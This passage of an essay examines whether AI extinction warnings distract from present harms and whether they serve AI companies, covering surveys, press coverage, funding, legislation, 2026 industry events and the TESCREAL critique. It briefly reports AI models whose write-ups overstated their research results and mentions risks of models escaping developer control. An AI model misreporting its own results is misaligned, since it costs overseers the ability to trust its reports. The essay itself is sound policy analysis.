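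The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Participants still considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, and considered AI more capable of causing the immediate risks. If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen among those who read the extinction headlines. The table shows how those ratings changed.

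| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
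| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted value accounts for the number of tests, because 69 tests should produce three or four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one in Study 1 remains statistically significant after adjustment. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. After reading about extinction, people thought the immediate harms of AI would matter less if they occurred, as the critics would expect. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the 0.05 threshold, but the evidence is almost as strong as it would be at 0.049.

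Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall. In it, Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on the same scale and found a small increase. Its estimate should also be more precise, because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Working backward from the reported p-value gives a 95 percent confidence interval for Study 3 of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The same calculation for the other two ten-point ratings in Study 3 also makes a fall of much more than 0.2 points unlikely.

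However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. The fall is also psychologically plausible, since a biased hiring program may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi's title says that such narratives "do not distract", but the numbers better support the more cautious wording in their results section, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

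Grunewald's figures on searches and followers also concern public attention. Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onward to estimate how searches about AI and extinction affected searches for 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms or military AI. Ten of them showed no effect distinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to raise searches for Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. It seemed to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Grunewald discusses copyright as a possible exception but doesn't comment on the fall for "AI ethics", which is small but also fits the critics' charge.

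The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing besides general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is not accurate. "Copyright" is also a very broad search term. In any case, searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" were well above their earlier level after the warnings spread, perhaps because searches for everything to do with AI had risen.

On Twitter, AI ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. Bender and Meredith Whittaker, both critics of the extinction warnings, saw sudden jumps. But people may have looked up or followed Bender because she was arguing about extinction, so these numbers may reflect interest in the dispute more than in data workers or wrongful arrests.

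More recently, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilization. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organizations behind the paper, says in its summary that concern about AI rises when people hear about closer harms, such as disruption to employment. If so, extinction warnings probably have not distracted the public from present harms, though campaigners may still have spent money on the less effective message.

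### What an experiment with headlines can't settle

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test the most direct way for one story to displace another, which is for an editor to print it instead. Their control group read nothing, but an editor who drops an article about extinction prints something else, possibly an article about biased software.

By February 2024, the participants had already lived through almost a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had changed what people worried about, they would have affected the control group too, and reading five more headlines might make little difference.

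The larger difficulty is that the survey participants were not the people who allocate money and legislative time. Participants could rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. Foundation officers have to choose which projects to fund, and committee chairs have to choose which bills get a hearing. They might remain deeply concerned about discrimination and still give the money or the hearing to something else. Alarm about extinction could also help address discrimination, if it makes governments willing to regulate AI at all and laws on discrimination pass as a result.

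*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes was also cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present problems.

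### Press coverage

Newspapers have covered other AI risks far more than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the articles that mentioned effects of AI and summarize the negative effects, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. When they sorted the summaries into six categories, existential risks came fifth, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks.

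The press gave environmental risks the least space. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had put environmental harm first in 2021, so one of their main concerns got less coverage than extinction, a danger they considered imaginary. That fits the distraction claim, but the coverage would look the same if journalists had never been very interested in AI's environmental costs.

Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve the text of most articles, often because of paywalls, so some of the most influential newspapers may be missing. They also report results for the whole period together. Testing the distraction claim would require comparing coverage before and after the spring of 2023 and estimating what the press would have covered without the warnings. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that the press emphasizes "Socioeconomic & Environmental risks". Because that category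 combines two kinds of risk, this finding doesn't contradict the low ranking of environmental harm on its own.

A small share of coverage can still have a large effect if it reaches policymakers. Ministers and their advisers read a few newspapers closely, and one front-page story about extinction in the week before a summit may influence them more than a hundred articles about chatbots in schools.

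### Money

Grunewald's evidence on money comes from two American foundations that were already supporting AI ethics. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. The MacArthur Foundation raised its two-year support for AI for the People, another AI ethics group, from $200,000 to $350,000. In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms, though they did not say over how many years.

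These organizations did not lose their funding in the months after the warnings, which rules out the worst version of the claim but not much else. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Grunewald could not determine when in 2023 MacArthur awarded its grants. Both foundations were also committed to this kind of work, and displacement is more likely among donors who were new to AI and could have funded either cause.

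Crawford's complaint in 2016 about "millions of dollars" has a similar weakness. Increased spending on extinction risk means a loss for AI ethics only if the donors would otherwise have funded AI ethics. Some would have given to global health or other causes unrelated to AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the effect on funding as an open question in 2026.

### Lawmakers' time

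The editors of *Nature*, like Hanna and Bender, worried most about extinction warnings distracting lawmakers. Grunewald's main evidence on this point is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League and a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, told NPR that it was "very encouraging" to see protections from algorithmic discrimination in the order. She kept her objection to the warnings, saying in the same interview she was concerned that AI systems "can kill us slowly already". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending those protections, but extinction warnings were not the reason.

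Grunewald also lists bills that members of Congress introduced in the second half of 2023, on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so these bills are better evidence of interest in the subjects than of time spent on them.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and the other had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with the wider harms. Grunewald finds this reasonable, since a summit suits dangers that are necessarily global. But heads of government rarely meet to discuss AI, and most of the discussion of risk at this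 meeting concerned extinction-related subjects, as the critics had predicted.

Swoboda and colleagues add evidence from 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He explained the veto partly by saying that the bill overlooked smaller, specialized models that could be just as disruptive. Concern about less spectacular risks thus helped to stop a bill about catastrophe. The veto shows that the governor was not distracted from present harms, but it is weaker evidence about the legislature, whose members had spent time on the bill.

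Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction claim "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They break the claim into steps and ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They concede some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, may help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

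Their conclusion is fair if "unsupported" means that critics haven't shown their claim to be true. It doesn't prove the claim false, because the evidence against it is also thin. None of these writers counted hearings or the hours officials spent on each subject, the obvious way to find out whether lawmakers' attention moved.

### How much attention a small chance deserves

Grunewald's last piece of evidence is a comparison with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that the worst climate scenarios distract from habitat loss or overfishing. Grunewald doubts that this proves much, because nearly everyone who cares about the present effects of climate change also takes the future ones seriously and so has little reason to complain. In AI, many people who care about present harms think that the extinction risk is not real, or that nobody can know whether it is. Grunewald concludes that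 the argument about distraction is really about the size of the risk.

Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote a reply to *Nature*. A first version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), mocked the idea that "we can't be worried about two things at the same time". In his later article, Price concentrated on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

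Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might endanger everyone, Price suggests starting from commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and he calls even that a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

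The two sides therefore don't carry the same burden of proof. Someone who wants the risk taken seriously needs to show only that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside needs to be extremely confident that it is. The editors of *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", but Price thought they could not have had the expertise to be that confident.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let any sufficiently terrible story, however far-fetched, stop people from doing almost anything. Price accepts this in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent.

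Richards and colleagues had already criticized this kind of argument as a version of Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero outweighs everything else. They wrote that people don't set priorities that way in practice. Governments, for example, spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike that could destroy humanity, because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They also argued that prioritizing extinction can hurt work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true.

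The two positions are closer than they sound. Richards and colleagues think some research on extinction risk is worthwhile, but object to making it a global priority. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and wants people who study near and distant risks to work together. Even the asteroid example fits his view fairly well, since his principle implies that it is worth spending a modest amount to watch for an unlikely disaster.

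But the principle only establishes which risks people may not ignore. To divide a budget, a funder also has to know how much harm another million dollars would prevent in each case. Nobody can count extinctions avoided, so this is easier to estimate for work on present harms, where an auditor can check, for example, whether a corrected program gives fewer defendants the wrong score.

Richards and colleagues' argument depends on their estimate that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. They based it partly on the state of technology in 2023, when AI relied on people to mine its materials, build its chips and run its power plants, and when robotics was advancing much more slowly than software. They described each step toward automating that work as a checkpoint that would help show when the danger was becoming more pressing. By their reasoning, extinction risk should become a higher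 priority as AI passes those checkpoints.

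## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

When Bender accused AI companies of telling the public to "look over here", she was also saying that they profit from it. Many critics agree, and they have given four explanations of how a company could profit from warning that its product might kill everyone. The warnings may advertise the product's power. They may attract engineers and investors who want to be part of something so important. They may lead to rules that the largest companies help to write. And they may lead people to blame the machine, instead of the company that built it, when something goes wrong.

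All four are claims about effects and don't depend on anyone's motives. Ryan Calo, the law professor who wrote with Crawford in 2016, distinguished effects from motives in a 2023 essay for Undark. He knew many of the people who had signed that May's extinction statement and thought most of them were genuinely concerned, but he still asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He answered in part that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing products that discriminate or pollute. He predicted that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to computer science labs willing to adopt the language of longtermism.

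### Danger as advertising

Warnings about AI can attract customers because the danger is supposed to come from the same capability that customers pay for. A system that might outwit humanity can presumably also do routine office work. An airline that warned of crashes, by contrast, would lose passengers, because a crash shows that the airplane is bad. Calo called doomsaying "great marketing" and thought it worked through the more ordinary fear that any business, agency or classroom without AI would be left behind.

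The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already named the general pattern "criti-hype" in 2021. Such criticism accepts a company's boasts about its technology but treats the result as terrible instead of wonderful. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", an exaggerated story about how well Meta can make people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds repeats that sales pitch.

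Vinsel was criticizing technology's critics, including academics who care about present harms. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his 2024 complaint that progressive researchers who publicly condemn technology's injustices often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now. AI ethics researchers can therefore produce criti-hype too.

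The AI Now Institute applied a similar idea to extinction in its 2025 report on the AI industry. It compared the warnings to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something publicizes it. The institute argued that extinction warnings draw attention to the systems they are meant to restrain, "fueling adoption and bolstering industry players". The writer Richard Seymour makes the same charge about the 2026 warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is "maximally important".

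None of these writers measured whether the warnings help sell AI. Hoes and Gilardi came closest. They found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, but they did not ask whether people wanted to buy AI products.

If the warnings were advertisements, events in 2026 suggest they didn't make the industry popular. The warnings were especially prominent that September. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials saw AI's leaders as a "monumental political liability". In November, midterm voters were "unhappy about AI", according to a comment in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Worries about data centers and jobs may explain that unhappiness better than fear of extinction does. Calo's explanation could hold even while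 the companies lose public support, because a hospital manager can dislike AI and still buy it for fear of falling behind.

### Recruits and investors

The AI Now Institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". In its account, people describe AGI as so powerful, and in such vague terms, that pursuing it takes priority over everything else. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway. By this reasoning, if AGI has the best chance of solving climate change, the world needs more data centers, however much energy they use.

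The same promise keeps money coming in. Companies improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power, which only a few of them could afford. Investors will go on paying for this as long as they expect something enormous to come of it. The institute argues that promises and warnings both help sustain this investment because both depict AI as supremely capable. It quotes OpenAI's statement at its 2015 launch that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. It also cites a 2025 news story about Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued the company at $30 billion before it had a product.

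Bender and Hanna make a related argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025), that people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to end humanity are promoting the same exaggerated picture. In an encyclopedia article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes how salespeople carry out the con, using the impression that a mind is behind fluent text to sell quite different systems under the same name. She connects this "parlor trick" with the $150.79 billion that private investors put into AI in 2024, a record at the time.

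The best evidence about recruitment comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Amodei presents this as a way of raising standards across the industry, and it may be one. It also means that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire engineers its rivals wanted. But these recruits were responding to what the company did, not just to predictions of disaster.

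Anthropic's share offering on November 19, 2026, is the obvious test of how investors respond to such warnings. It raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei had spent the autumn calling for a slowdown in AI development, which evidently did not deter buyers.

It is much less clear whether the warnings attracted investors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) mentions more ordinary reasons to invest, including two consecutive profitable quarters and a potential market that the company put at $30 trillion. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, has attracted investors without such warnings. In September its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered Amodei with the advice to "run as fast as you can" (quoted from the Guardian in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent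 AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether the warnings help the company either. According to *Fortune*, the shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it. In between, on November 30, Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, and Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Investors may have bought shares because of the discovery, the essay, or neither. A belief that AI is extremely powerful could lead some people to warn about it and others to invest in it, so warnings and investment could rise together even if the warnings attracted no money.

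### Rules for products and rules for the future

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the United States Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke a license. Companies seldom ask for such regulation, but it can help an established company, because complying often costs large and small companies about the same and so hurts newcomers more. Lawmakers also consult the established company's experts about what the rules should be. Altman wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source projects from the requirements, which would remove the established company's cost advantage but not its influence over the rules.

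A week later he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would leave Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days. Calo thought it revealing that the man who had signed a statement about extinction was also warning Europe against burdensome rules.

In June 2023 *Time* reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken the EU's AI Act. Some lawmakers wanted to classify general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved that June did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its comments.

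OpenAI asked for strict rules on models that nobody had built yet while resisting them for GPT-3, which it was already selling. Someone who fears a future superintelligence could sincerely consider GPT-3 harmless by comparison, but the Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, where a system can do harm without being intelligent. OpenAI's position is the strongest evidence from 2023 for the critics' view, though it doesn't show that the talk of extinction helped the lobbying succeed.

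The critics have a harder time explaining what happened to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and face legal liability if their models caused a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it. If companies warned of extinction because they wanted regulation, they should have welcomed this bill, which addressed the kind of risk they warned about and exempted small startups.

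OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should handle the subject. Anthropic asked for weaker terms, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

So the companies did not simply want to be regulated. They may still have wanted rules they could write themselves, and SB 1047 came from outside the companies. But critics can't treat all support for a bill as regulatory capture and all opposition as hypocrisy, because then nothing a company did could count in its favor. It is fairer to ask how much the terms of each proposal would burden the company that wants them.

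### The calls to slow down in 2026

AI companies gave critics much more to examine in September 2026. The first part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, for democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of development together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police".

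Gebru gave an interview two days later, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said executives such as Altman, Amodei and Musk were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty, unreliable ones. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws, which she called "regulatory capture".

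David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, was also suspicious of the companies. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested somebody had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off that month's alarm. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies they could slow down on their own and that product liability should discipline AI, without a system of government approval. Sacks and Gebru both wanted to hold AI companies to ordinary liability law, though they have little else in common.

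Two weeks after Gebru's interview, *Politico* obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
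- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Discrimination and the treatment of data workers are not on the list.
- Independent evaluators would inspect the labs and their models, but the labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- Federal law would override some state laws on AI.

This looks much like what critics had predicted, and the angriest response came from people who fear extinction. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members. He thought the draft might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety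 bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company would revise the text.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He writes that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it, so Anthropic had asked for too little. Hashim and Mowshowitz noticed where the draft fell short of Anthropic's stated fear because they share much of that fear. Their reaction is evidence against treating the companies and the people worried about extinction as one interest group.

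In November, Amodei asked for more in the second part of his essay, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Gebru's complaint about self-regulation applies more to the September accord than to this proposal.

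Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, while many smaller companies are building custom ones. The danger is real, but its severity depends on which companies the law would cover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies most of its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal law with a similar threshold would put few of its costs on startups, while one that covered every customized model would put smaller companies at the disadvantage Sacks fears.

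Even with a generous threshold, Amodei's company would have helped write the law. The columnist Timothy Carney objects to this in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026). He says industry doesn't need to capture the rules because it has "custody, as the father of the regulations". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he doesn't want the head of the leading company to decide how fast the race goes.

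However, a slower race does not obviously favor the leader. If every company had to slow down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. But a waiting period that applies only when a much stronger model appears first delays whoever builds that model, which gives competitors time to catch up. VandeHei and Allen, citing Amodei's essay, report that Anthropic has already postponed the release of its strongest models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, a larger sacrifice than the white papers and workshops Calo had predicted.

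So far the companies have captured very little regulation, because there has been little of it. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton expected more interest from the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January. That prospect dismays Bender and Hanna. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, criticize leading Democrats for moving closer to the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters" after voters had rejected AI boosters and data centers.

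### Blaming the machine

A sentence such as "AI may escape human control" leaves out the people who built the AI. Critics argue that such talk makes a company's decisions look like the behavior of a machine. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots coauthors made this point in their 2023 reply to the pause letter, writing that builders, not artifacts, are accountable.

Bender's encyclopedia article explains how responsibility gets lost, drawing on four causes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems responsible for it. Software licenses deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer because it is closest to the harm. One of Bender's examples is the Albanian government, which announced in 2025 that a chatbot would serve as a minister and decide who won public contracts.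 Officials who treat its output as the decision are avoiding a judgment they have a duty to make.

These examples concern systems already in use. Saying that extinction warnings work the same way is a further claim, and the company leaders themselves differ on this point. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in November 2026 that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A reader could conclude that nobody would be at fault if disaster followed. Amodei, by contrast, rejects in his essay the image of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which would make it hard for him to blame the technology for a disaster.

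AI companies' warnings can be used against them in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

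A defendant who knew about a danger is generally in a worse position than one who didn't, and AI executives have said for years that they know. Warnings sometimes protect the company that issues them. American cigarette makers, for example, spent decades telling juries that smokers had read the label on the pack. But smokers chose to buy the cigarettes, while most of the people AI might kill have no say in whether a company trains a model. The court has not decided the case, and the plaintiffs may lose, but they are using the warnings to try to hold companies responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings mainly shift blame to the machine.

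### A fear older than the companies

The leaders of AI companies did not invent the fear they are accused of exploiting. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. The organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, fifteen years before OpenAI.

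Amodei says that he worked on AI's risks as early as 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". This is weaker evidence, because he was already working in the AI industry.

This history shows that nobody made up the danger to sell chatbots, but companies could still benefit from it now, since advertisers often use old fears. According to the AI Now Institute, the term AGI dates from 1997, and companies like OpenAI adopted it in the 2010s, first as shorthand for a machine that could rival people and later for marketing.

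People who already feared that AI could cause extinction also did much to help the companies. Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer, and he admits that being in front "also accelerates the field". The AI Now Institute says that those who spoke most loudly about existential risk did as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If so, people who sincerely feared extinction helped to create the companies that now profit from that fear.

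Some of the people giving warnings are acting against their employers' interests. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe the companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Some reportedly want to stop training new models entirely, which would soon leave their employers with nothing new to sell.

### Whether the companies exaggerate

Critics often add that the companies exaggerate what AI can do. Bender repeated in her encyclopedia article that language models only manipulate linguistic form, and added that no technology sold as AI lives up to the claims made for it. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described current models as shallow. It cited scholars who argued that AI "cannot, in fact, create" and can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made. It also objected that benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam test only the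 ability to answer clear, closed questions.

Results from 2026 contradict those claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The answer could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew it. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The attack on encryption that Anthropic disclosed in November needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

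AI this capable can still be unreliable at other work. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Progress in mathematics also doesn't show that AI is likely to kill everyone. But critics can no longer dismiss the warnings by saying that the systems are too weak to be dangerous.

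The claim that extinction warnings serve AI companies doesn't depend on whether the warnings are accurate. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) set aside whether hype is accurate and argue that it is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it entrenches the industry. They say it concentrates power and resources, spreads AI rapidly, and leaves the public little control over where the technology goes. On their account, teaching people to spot exaggeration would not be enough, so they recommend undermining the credibility of those who spread hype and organizing people to pursue other plans for AI.

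AI's progress in 2026 doesn't weaken this version of the argument and may even strengthen it, since a few companies controlling a technology is more worrying when the technology is powerful. A true warning can also be good advertising, but if the danger is real, the public has a reason to want the warning even if the company profits from it. For example, a drug company that discloses a fatal side effect may gain a reputation for honesty, but patients are still better off knowing.

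If the executives are right about the danger, their warnings help the plaintiffs in the Public Citizen suit. Critics who insist that the warnings are hype give up that support, because a court has less danger to prevent if the executives are exaggerating to sell a product. These critics could instead sue over misleading advertising, which California's unfair competition law also covers. The remedy would be an order to stop making false claims, and the companies could go on training their models.

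## The TESCREAL argument about ideology

Profit explains why companies keep trying to build AGI better than it explains why anyone started. Around 2010 the people who talked about AGI were on the fringe of the field and had almost nothing to sell. Gebru and Torres think these people were acting on beliefs about the future. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they traced the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. They had started using the acronym the year before. In a public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they needed it because listing every movement after every name in their draft had become unmanageable.

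Their argument has four steps:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and the other six movements descend from it or have close ties to it.
2. The movements share members, institutions and funders.
3. They also share the goal of a transformed future in which "posthuman" beings surpass humanity. AGI is the means to that future, so the goal drives the race to build it.
4. Companies in the race describe their work as "safety" and as a benefit to all humanity, and this language shields them from accountability for systems that harm people now.

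*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, discusses the fourth step under the heading "Co-opting safety". The evidence for the fourth step is different from the evidence for the first, and a reader can accept the fourth without accepting the first.

### Seven movements and one outlook

The table draws on a guide to the paper by Globaia. "Rationalism" here means an internet-based community, not the school of philosophy.

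| Movement | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. | The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957; a movement formed in the late 1980s. |
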